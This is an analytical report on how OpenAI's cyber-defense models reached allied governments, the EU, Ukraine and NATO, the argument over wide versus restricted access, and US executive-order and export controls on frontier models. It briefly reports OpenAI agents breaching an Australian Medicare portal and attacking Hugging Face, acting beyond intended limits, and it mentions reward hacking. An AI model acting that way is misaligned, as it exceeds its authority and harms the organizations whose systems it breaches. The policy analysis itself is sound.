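Axios reported that OpenAI's June list of partners consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. If Kwon's account of the order in which members joined was complete, Australia was not yet in GTAC in late May, so it either joined in the next few weeks or had some other arrangement. OpenAI already ran a general program there, OpenAI for Australia, which covers computing infrastructure, training and support for the local AI industry. The June list doesn't show how far the cyber partnership went beyond that program. Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

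Britain's absence from the list is more surprising, because the UK AISI already had GPT-5.4-Cyber by 16 April. That relationship continued, and in October, when OpenAI announced an agreement with NASK, a Polish research institute, it said its work with the UK AISI and similar bodies had helped fix vulnerabilities in AI agents. But the UK AISI tests models, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would need its own access to use one for defense.

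The British government also has a general memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which lets customers keep their data in the UK. This could make it easier for a British agency to sign up, but it isn't an agreement on cyber models. At least one British company, the security firm Sophos, had access to the general model GPT-5.5 in May. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* lists it among the model's users, along with Telefónica and Scalable Capital.

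OpenAI may have left Britain off the list because it counted only formal partnerships, because an agency inside GCHQ preferred not to be mentioned, or because Britain had not yet signed up. The list does not show which explanation is correct.

The same uncertainty applies to New Zealand, for which there is even less evidence. Axios mentioned the country in April only when listing the Five Eyes members. New Zealand's cyber agency joined the June warning about AI-assisted attacks, which shows that it was concerned about the threat but not that it had access to a model.

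### The offers to the EU and South Korea

OpenAI's offer to the European Commission became public on 11 May, less than three weeks after the Axios report on the Five Eyes. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said it would make GPT-5.5-Cyber available to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office, which supervises advanced models under EU law. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company had also begun contacting member states.

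The timing was good for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026) reported that European finance officials were pressing Anthropic to give local organizations access to Mythos. They feared European companies would fall behind American ones in preparing for AI-assisted attacks. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had just declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

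The Commission wanted access partly for supervision. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it would allow officials to "follow deployment of the model very closely". The offer therefore covered at least two purposes, supervising the model and using it to protect networks. The UK AISI's tests measured how well the models attacked a simulated company, so they don't support TechRepublic's inference that European institutions could now defend themselves as well as they could with Mythos. The offer also didn't mean that the Commission's staff had started using the model.

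OpenAI's approach to South Korea is the fullest example of how it briefs an allied government. Sasha Baker, who had spoken at the Washington event, visited on 18 May and demonstrated the company's latest cyber models. The audience included officials from the science, foreign and interior ministries, the financial regulator and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, DigitalToday reported. Eight days later, Kwon met a vice minister to formalize the cooperation, and the internet agency took charge of the practical work. Customers pay by the amount of text the models process, at individually negotiated prices, so governments may well pay different rates.

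### What European agencies found

Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and that all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents at EU institutions, also used models from several developers in a review of 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws it found and confirmed 95% of them.

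That is an impressive rate, since false alarms can waste much of a small team's time. But it covers only the reports that maintainers had assessed, and the agencies may already have discarded weaker ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own tools. The review also examined source code rather than running applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), so it would have missed many problems in how organizations set up their systems.

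The most complete example comes from Poland, where the national incident response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment. CERT Polska's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen, which suggests that attackers were already using at least one of the flaws.

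This account names an agency, a product and a completed repair, unlike OpenAI's account of its help for American water utilities. It doesn't establish how many of the six flaws the Polish researchers would have found without AI. People outside Poland benefit too, because anyone with the affected MikroTik equipment can install the fixes.

### Ukraine

On 23 September OpenAI announced that it would offer Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. The country's incident response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that the access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol. By November OpenAI said Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation was using Daybreak.

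Sol, a general model, completed very few of the most advanced security requests in OpenAI's tests. Ukrainian teams could use it to review old code and develop fixes, but they would need a specialized model or their own experts for much of the exploit work. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has given them a specialized model.

The limit to civilian infrastructure is hard to apply in a war because the same telephone network can serve a hospital and an army unit, and a patch protects both. OpenAI's ban on offensive operations is therefore probably the more meaningful restriction.

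### NATO and the 300 billion tokens

On 17 November OpenAI disclosed that it was working with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's information technology. The agency gives NATO's core institutions, which are separate from the member governments, access to OpenAI's cyber models. Britain and Canada belong to NATO, but this arrangement doesn't give their national agencies access.

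OpenAI wrote that NATO had used up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" per month. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads as input or writes as output.

A model working through a long task may process the same text many times. Suppose it starts with 50,000 tokens of code and takes 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of commands and results. If it rereads everything at every step, it will process about 10 million tokens, although the code and additions total only 150,000. In a month, 300 billion tokens would cover about 30,000 such tasks, or far fewer if the programs were larger or the tasks longer. The word "raw" may mean that OpenAI counted repeated text in full, although AI companies often charge less for it.

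The figure shows that NATO had gone well beyond a demonstration, because a few officials typing questions could not produce this much text. It doesn't measure how many flaws NATO found or fixed, and a badly designed tool can use more tokens than a good one for the same result. "Up to" also suggests the figure is a peak, and EconoTimes noted that OpenAI didn't specify the period it covers.

The price NATO pays isn't public. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens a month would cost $300,000. Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, said the agency would learn about consumption and costs from wider use, which would also help it "evaluate competing solutions". NATO apparently hasn't settled on OpenAI as its long-term supplier.

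NATO's cyber defense center also used Daybreak in Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. Participants built and tested AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Zorz doesn't report how well the agents performed.

### Whether the Five Eyes mattered as a channel

The Five Eyes look more like an early group of prospects than a channel through which OpenAI distributed its models. The order in which its dealings with allies became public supports this:

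| Date in 2026 | Ally | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | United Kingdom | The UK AISI has GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing |
| 22 April | Four Five Eyes allies | Axios reports that briefings are starting |
| 11 May | European Commission | Offer of a newer cyber model |
| Late May | Canada, South Korea and Japan | OpenAI names them as members of GTAC |
| June | Australia, France, Germany, Poland and EU institutions | OpenAI lists them as partners |
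| 23 September | Ukraine | Offer of Daybreak |
| 17 November | NATO | OpenAI reports actual use |

OpenAI seems to have made separate arrangements with each government, and to have offered them to countries outside the Five Eyes as well. It announced South Korea and Japan as members of GTAC before it listed Australia as a partner, and its June list contained only two of the four US allies in the Five Eyes. If OpenAI had worked through the Five Eyes, the member countries would probably have joined together, or at least before other countries.

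Five Eyes membership may still have helped a country get an early briefing. Canada was briefed second, after the United States, and its close security ties with Washington could have made it an easy first choice among the allies. In early May, Axios reported that OpenAI was helping "international allies" sign up for permissive versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Axios didn't name the allies or say whether any had finished signing up, and by then the phrase could have included countries outside the Five Eyes.

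OpenAI has since planned for a wider group of countries. In its 3 September announcement of a $1 billion program for essential services, it wrote that it intended to extend the American model to partner countries "in the coming weeks".

### What an ally risks by depending on OpenAI

A government that uses OpenAI's models to search its networks for weaknesses may be revealing those weaknesses to a foreign company. As protection, Kwon offered South Korea data processing and storage inside the country and, for some customers, no data storage at all.

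Keeping data in Seoul or London doesn't put it beyond the reach of American courts, because US law can require American companies to hand over data they control abroad. Not storing the data gives stronger protection, although OpenAI's newer version of that arrangement still alerts the company when its software suspects misuse. Canada may worry less than France about American legal access, since it already shares a great deal of intelligence with Washington, but both face the same risk of someone breaking into OpenAI's systems.

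The second risk is losing access. OpenAI's terms let it suspend customers or make continued use conditional on "additional requirements or limitations". The US government could intervene too. By early May the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos because of national security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cited. Japanese banks got GPT-5.5 after negotiations between Tokyo and Washington, and the US government later limited foreign users' access to some American models.

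A government that lost access would keep the patches it had already installed. But it could no longer use the model to check new software, while attackers might still have similar tools. An agency that had replaced analysts with the model would be hurt most. Having a second supplier, as Canada does through its arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, protects a government if one company cuts off access, but not if the US government blocks both.

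Some Canadians object to relying on OpenAI at all. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) accuses the company of hiding what it knew about the person responsible for a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, while it lobbied Ottawa for business. It also asks whether Canada's $2 billion program for domestic computing power will benefit Canadians or just go to American technology companies. The essay is about AI in general, but trust matters at least as much when a supplier may learn about flaws in government networks.

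Chris Lehane told The Logic that OpenAI wanted to be "a constructive partner" in helping Canada and similar countries build sovereign AI, meaning AI under national control. The company was also considering helping Canada expand its computing capacity. Data centers in Canada would address some concerns about where data goes, but they wouldn't give Canada control of OpenAI's models, which the company could still withdraw or change.

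The EU is seeking access to American models while trying to reduce its need for them. In a July factsheet, the European Commission (2026) promised a plan by the end of 2026 to help European organizations get the most advanced cyber tools. It also promised secure testing environments in 2027 and a call for bids to build Europe's own capacity to evaluate models. In the accompanying announcement, the European Commission (2026) said it would launch a competition for companies and researchers to develop AI security tools. The EU also has more leverage than a small ally such as New Zealand. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

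### Why allies may accept the risk

The main argument for using OpenAI's models now is that the flaws already exist and attackers won't wait for a national alternative. Canada's computing program runs over five years and the EU's testing environments are due in 2027, while Ukraine deals with attacks every day. An ally that uses an American model for a year and then loses access to it will still have fixed more flaws than one that waited, provided it keeps its own specialists.

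Kwon also claimed that OpenAI had enough computing capacity to offer wider access than Project Glasswing. If so, it could serve governments that a more selective supplier might leave out. In its August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI asked governments to speed up trusted access programs and wrote that "no single company should control the future". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this request because it runs one of these programs and decides who gets in. Speeding them up could still be the right policy, especially for public services that can't afford their own researchers.

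Not all of this work requires the most advanced model. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told members of the European Parliament in May that companies were already patching their own flaws with less sophisticated models, LaCasse reported. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, urged governments not to neglect basic security while they pursued access to new models. These points make dependence look less dangerous, because an agency that lost its best model could continue much of its work with others.

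Testing several developers' models together, as ENISA does, makes it easier to switch suppliers, but it doesn't remove the risk from Washington if the best models are all American. Poland's approach is also reassuring because CERT Polska's researchers directed the search and checked the results themselves, so they would still know how to do the work if their access ended.

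## The national-security case for equipping many defenders, and the objections

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, the policy plan that Sasha Baker signed. OpenAI argued that the United States and its allies would be safer if many defenders soon had advanced cyber models. The plan does not record what officials heard at the Washington demonstration on 21 April, but they probably heard a similar argument, since OpenAI had already listed "democratized access" among its principles when it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Chris Lehane defended wider access at the event.

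### OpenAI's argument

Put in order, the reasoning in the plan has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers already use AI for phishing, malware and reconnaissance (studying a target before an attack), and mid-tier models are good enough to do real harm.
2. The strongest cyber abilities will soon spread beyond a few leading American laboratories, because techniques leak out, competitors adapt and open-source alternatives improve.
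3. The lead that the United States and its allies now have is therefore temporary.
4. Defenders who get the tools during that lead can turn it into a lasting advantage, mainly by patching faster and building more secure systems.
5. Vetting, monitoring and the power to withdraw access can prevent most misuse.
6. Trusted defenders should therefore get these models widely and quickly.

OpenAI called this policy "controlled acceleration". It rejected both unrestricted release and confining the models to "a small number of selected organizations". Anthropic's Project Glasswing was the obvious example of such a restriction, though the plan doesn't name Anthropic.

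OpenAI gave reasons for the claims about attackers and the spread of AI, but it gave much less support for the claim that early access produces lasting security. It wrote that it was "confident" AI could shift the balance toward defense, but cited no experiment, cost estimate or count of repaired flaws. The plan's only figure for defensive use is the over 15 million messages a month that people send ChatGPT asking whether something is a scam.

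The company was also less certain about how quickly cyber-capable AI would spread than its main argument suggests. It wrote that such AI would "almost certainly" become available around the world, but elsewhere in the plan it wanted to work with governments to "validate" the risk that competitors in hostile countries would quickly follow. The two statements are compatible because the first gives no date, but the case for hurrying depends on how soon the spread happens.

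### Anthropic's case for a small circle

Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's tighter control of its models. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* quoted the reasons Anthropic gave when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but eventually wanted users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and it intended to refine them on a less dangerous model. Willison found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

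Mythos Preview's skill at building attacks worried Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this "one of our primary motivations" for avoiding a general release. The model could turn flaws into exploit primitives, which are building blocks such as the ability to overwrite a chosen part of a computer's memory. It could then combine them into a complete attack. A single flaw is often of little use to an intruder who can't do this, so such a model gives less skilled attackers an ability they lacked.

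Anthropic also argued that a few users could protect many people. When it widened Glasswing in June, it wrote that many of the new partners maintained code that other organizations, including governments, relied on. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A repair to such code protects everyone who installs the update, even if they have never used Mythos.

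That argument works for shared software, but it applies poorly to a county water utility's badly configured controller or a payment program that only one federal agency runs. OpenAI's case for equipping many defenders is most convincing for systems like these, because no Glasswing partner is likely to look at them.

The two companies' policies soon became more alike. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use with safeguards against hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both companies now had two tracks, but they still disagreed, mainly about how many organizations should get the less restricted models.

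### The White House and Mythos

On the day OpenAI published its plan, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to widen access to Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relayed the story and put the planned total at 120 companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* explained that about 70 of these would be new, and cited Bloomberg, which had spoken to an anonymous administration official.

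Officials reportedly had two reasons, security and computing power. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic disputed this. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing additional users with the government.

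The White House therefore wanted to give access to a smaller group than Anthropic did, but this is weak evidence that officials rejected OpenAI's general argument. One of their reasons, a concern about computing power, has nothing to do with whether equipping more defenders would be dangerous, and no report makes clear which reason mattered more. Axios also reported that OpenAI was signing up federal agencies, state and local governments and allies, and mentioned no White House objection.

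### What attackers already do with AI

Attackers do use AI, but the evidence supports a milder claim than the word "accelerating" in OpenAI's plan suggests. The security researcher Joshua Saxe favors wide access but thinks "the sky is not falling". In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) writes that attackers use AI for reconnaissance, phishing, translation and help with code. Threat reports from the large AI companies and an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mostly describe improvements to existing methods. VulnCheck also found that attackers had rarely used AI-discovered flaws.

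If criminals can do well with mid-tier models, withholding the best ones from defenders won't stop them. That supports OpenAI's case for equipping defenders, but defenders can also do a lot with mid-tier models. In their August open letter, OpenAI and its co-signers advised organizations to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and to save frontier models for the hardest problems. A government could accept everything OpenAI wrote about attackers and still start with a cheaper model than OpenAI's newest cyber model.

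Saxe also argues that wide access would help defenders more than attackers. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into almost any organization by traditional means, so it gains little from AI. Defenders are losing, so they have more reason to adopt AI quickly. They also outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Attackers are unlikely to rely on models whose owners watch for misuse and block it.

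This argument is persuasive about elite attackers but less so about everyone else. Irregular, the testing company, judged that GPT-5.4 would help moderately skilled operators most. Even if the best teams gain nothing, having many more competent ones would be a serious problem for a small hospital that no elite team has bothered to attack.

### How fast the abilities spread

Anthropic predicted that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities like those of Mythos Preview. Axios pointed out that 23 days after the Mythos announcement, the UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 could also complete the institute's simulated corporate attack.

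The result makes Anthropic's estimate look far too long. It doesn't show that such abilities were spreading beyond the leading American laboratories, as OpenAI had predicted they would, because OpenAI is one of those laboratories. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, are a better test of that prediction. Saxe puts them "only a few months behind" closed models and notes that attackers can remove the models' safety training, but gives no measurements.

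A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI's score on one set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A rival three months behind would have solved only about a quarter of the puzzles in November, but would have matched OpenAI's November score by February.

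This makes the phrase "temporary lead" ambiguous. No laboratory keeps a particular ability to itself for long, but the leaders may have developed a new one by the time the others catch up. In that case defenders get a series of short head starts, and they need a permanent budget for finding and patching vulnerabilities more than they need a single emergency effort.

OpenAI has described the same closing window throughout, calling it a "limited window" in April and August and a "brief period" in October. It gave no closing date in any of these statements, so the claim is hard to check. In its August letter, OpenAI was more specific about the threat, predicting that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. Incident data should give some indication by early 2027 of whether that prediction was right.

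Saxe goes further than OpenAI, whose plan explicitly ruled out unrestricted release, and thinks American companies should release stronger open-weight models as well. Saxe argues that stopping these abilities from spreading would require the United States and China to cooperate in a way they have failed to on other issues. Without such releases, Saxe fears, democracies will run much of their infrastructure on models under indirect Chinese control.

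### Whether a head start helps those who patch slowly

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of a defender that used early access well. With help from Mythos Preview, it shipped 271 additional fixes, more than 20 times its monthly average, in its April release, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. That page is advertising, but its figure is for fixes shipped, which is a better measure than flaws found. Mozilla had an unusual advantage because it writes and patches its own software and can send the patches directly to users.

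Most government agencies run software that other people wrote, and they have less time than before to patch its flaws. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, report that the interval between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has shrunk from months to days, and sometimes hours. The authors include the head of Estonia's cyber security center, although the first author works for a technology company with a public-sector business.

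Suppose a software company uses AI to find a flaw in its product and publishes a patch on 1 March, and an agency takes 60 days to install it. If attackers need 45 days to turn the patch into an exploit, the agency is vulnerable for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to two days, the agency is vulnerable for 58. If nobody else would have found the flaw, the agency would have been safer that spring if the company had never looked for it.

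A slow agency can still use early warning, for example to restrict access to the affected machine. The August letter recommends such compensating controls for systems that an operator can't patch without disrupting essential services. Raieste and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which functions must not fail. A small team would then at least know where to begin.

Better models won't automatically remove the delay. The British NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns in its summary that "Defenders can’t use AI in the same way attackers can", although they can still do a lot with it. One likely reason is that mistakes have worse consequences for defenders. A bad patch installed by a defender's AI agent could shut down a hospital's records system, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes one target can try another.

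A critic of the August letter, quoted in CPO Magazine, would rather governments dealt with such weaknesses before spending public money on AI. "I want to know that we have paid for the basics", the critic said, giving examples that included backups, secure remote access and taking industrial controllers off the public internet. In April, OpenAI listed aging systems and inconsistent patching among existing weaknesses. Access alone can't fix these, so the claim that a head start leads to lasting security holds much better for software makers than for the agencies that use their products.

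### Whether wider access means more leaks

Outsiders could gain access to a restricted model by using someone else's account or by stealing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run it. OpenAI's customers normally send requests to its servers and never receive the weights, so admitting more customers barely changes the risk of theft. OpenAI addressed that risk in the plan with internal measures, such as tighter staff access and better detection of unusual behavior.

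More customers do mean more accounts to hijack. If each approved organization has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 22% with 50 organizations. With 2,000, roughly the number OpenAI reported for Daybreak in September, at least one leak is practically certain, and the expected number is ten a year. The 0.5% is invented, but any plausible rate would give a similar comparison.

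Limiting access to a small group doesn't rule out leaks either. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* noted that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorized access to Mythos when only around 50 organizations had it. By 29 April, Anthropic had not named the outside vendor involved or explained how the failure happened, according to SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026).

OpenAI's plan to reach smaller organizations through security vendors and other intermediaries adds another risk. In August, it expanded its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program to bring its cyber models into more of these intermediaries' products, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warned that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto the intermediaries. It cited a report by the security company Guardz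 on how often attackers abuse the tools that service providers use to manage clients' computers remotely. An attacker who took over such a provider could get both a permissive model and access to its clients' networks.

Wider access will almost certainly cause more leaks, but a hijacked account does less harm if OpenAI can detect the misuse and cut it off, or if the attacker could have downloaded a model nearly as good. It does the most harm when the model is well ahead of all others. On that reasoning, Anthropic had good grounds for limiting Mythos Preview to a small group in early April, and OpenAI could more safely offer GPT-5.4-Cyber to a larger group because it was probably weaker at carrying out complete attacks.

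### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June

Two months after OpenAI began briefing the Five Eyes governments, the heads of their cyber agencies published a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, on a timeline of months rather than years.

They addressed the statement to boards and executives, and asked them to treat cyber risk as a core business responsibility. Leaders should give their security chiefs authority and resources, and should know whether their defenses will work in a real incident. The agencies also recommended five practical actions:

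- Cut unnecessary access and connections to the outside.
- Install patches faster.
- Deal with systems that their makers no longer support.
- Strengthen logins and review who can reach critical systems.
- Test plans for responding to a breach, on the assumption that one will occur.

The agency heads conceded that these actions "are not new", and none of them requires a frontier model. They urged organizations to use AI to find flaws, improve software and spot unusual activity, because attackers were already using it, but added that success "will not come from having the most tools".

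The statement does not endorse any company's product or take a position on how many organizations should have access to restricted models. OpenAI released its more capable version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on the same day, but the statement does not refer to it.

The agencies' warning supports OpenAI's claims that attackers use AI and that time is short, and it is valuable because none of the signatories sells models. However, some were using or seeking models, so they are not entirely detached, and they published no data behind their estimate of months. Their practical advice puts basic security first and AI tools second, which is closer to the position of the critic in CPO Magazine than to OpenAI's.

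### The company that warns of the danger also sells the remedy

OpenAI markets Daybreak as "The defense the AI era demands". The August letter also asked governments to fund cyber defense, and CPO Magazine reported that Google, Anthropic and leading security firms were among the signatories. Companies like these would probably receive much of any new funding.

The objection is strongest when it accepts that the danger is real. OpenAI builds models that make attacks easier, tells governments how serious the threat is, decides who may have the defensive version and charges for it. Each new model also gives customers a reason to pay for the same search again. A government that believes it must act soon has little time to compare suppliers or ask whether cheaper repairs should come first. In April, it would have had to decide without any published test results for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

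The subsidies don't remove the problem, because organizations that benefit from OpenAI's $1 billion commitment may come to rely on its products and later pay full price. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, since it announced the money while facing scrutiny over its own agent's break-in at Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026).

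Even so, OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make its warning false, and several organizations with nothing to sell broadly agree with it about the threat. The Five Eyes agencies expect rapid change, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field "already rapidly improving".

OpenAI's remedy has much less independent support. No outside body appears to have measured whether organizations with OpenAI's cyber models suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organizations without them. The August letter suggests suitable measures, including how many organizations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. If OpenAI published those figures for its government users, officials would need to worry less about its motives.

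Anthropic's opposite policy also suits its business. It sells security products too, and withholding a model from the public because of its power advertises that power. Since both companies can profit from their positions, their commercial interests don't show which is right about access.

### How the October blueprint changed the argument

On 21 October OpenAI published a second set of proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which it said built on the April plan. OpenAI still concluded that defenders should get advanced AI quickly, but it now also asked governments to impose security requirements, including on OpenAI itself.

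| | April plan | October blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | People who use AI for attacks | Such people, and AI systems that act beyond their intended limits |
| Security of AI companies | Measures that OpenAI promised to take | Requirements that governments should set |
| Role of governments | Share intelligence, set priorities and coordinate | The same kind of support, plus binding rules |

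The change came about because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, after which the company concluded that the whole industry needed stronger standards. Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". In April, OpenAI had asked governments to trust its controls on customers, but vetting could not have prevented the July attack, which involved no dishonest customer.

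OpenAI wants the rules to cover four groups: companies that develop frontier models, services that host them, organizations that offer them to the public, and users. Each would have to secure the systems it controls. If a hospital used an AI assistant, for example, the developer would protect the model, the hosting company its servers, the software supplier the assistant, and the hospital its own accounts and network.

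This division is reasonable, but the hospital may be the least able to comply. OpenAI paired the requirements with calls for investment in cyber defense and stronger public institutions, which suggests it saw the difficulty. Large AI companies can also afford compliance more easily than small competitors can, so calling for regulation isn't necessarily against OpenAI's interest.

The blueprint is the middle part of a larger program. An earlier document, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, proposed federal institutions that could evaluate frontier systems and build on state safety laws. A later part was to cover pacing, or how to keep AI development from moving faster than safety work.

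Some critics thought OpenAI and its competitors had neglected precautions they already knew about. McKinney and Python (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, said that AI developers had skipped basic security measures and detected most of the breaches long after they happened. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed faulty test environments that years-old standards could have prevented, and suggested that Congress require companies to report incidents. If companies ignored existing standards, the problem is harder to describe as new, and there is more reason to make those standards compulsory.

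Other critics worried about how lawmakers would use the security argument. Congress was considering several bills, including one that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models and another that would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) cautioned that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about such choices. The same caution applies to OpenAI's offer to governments, because agreeing that the threat is urgent doesn't determine who should decide which defenders get the models.

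OpenAI introduced its next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, 15 days after the blueprint, without waiting for new rules. The company said it had trained the model to be more cautious about users' intentions and less inclined toward reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

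## How the US government came to restrict later models, and what OpenAI's agents did to government systems

In April, government applicants for GPT-5.4-Cyber had to wait for OpenAI's decision. Nine weeks later, OpenAI was giving the federal government the names of customers who would get its newest model, and officials were reportedly approving them one by one. The officials were worried about the same abilities that OpenAI had demonstrated in Washington.

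### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Part of it resembles what OpenAI had asked for in its April policy plan. It gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced models "where appropriate". It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed.

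The order also gave officials a say in who gets such models first. The NSA's director sets a threshold of cyber ability, based on classified tests, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. In April, OpenAI had chosen the users of GPT-5.4-Cyber on its own. The NSA had been using Mythos Preview since that month, so the agency deciding which models needed review was already a user of one.

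The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public launch. Press reports usually described them as coming before the public release. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework, but they began restricting models well before then.

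### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Shortly after Trump signed the order, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June, so officials had the preview for a week at most.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. By the company's account, the letter required it to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew the models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

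Export law normally covers goods and technology that leave the country, such as advanced chips. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and without public comment. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, and it took the form commentators had expected. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of export law unprecedented because the government was targeting the mere use of a model.

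It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all, since the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include researchers needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers.** These could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use tools for cyberattacks.
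- **All foreign use of the model.** This has the weakest basis, because export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access.

Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis plausible on its face. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

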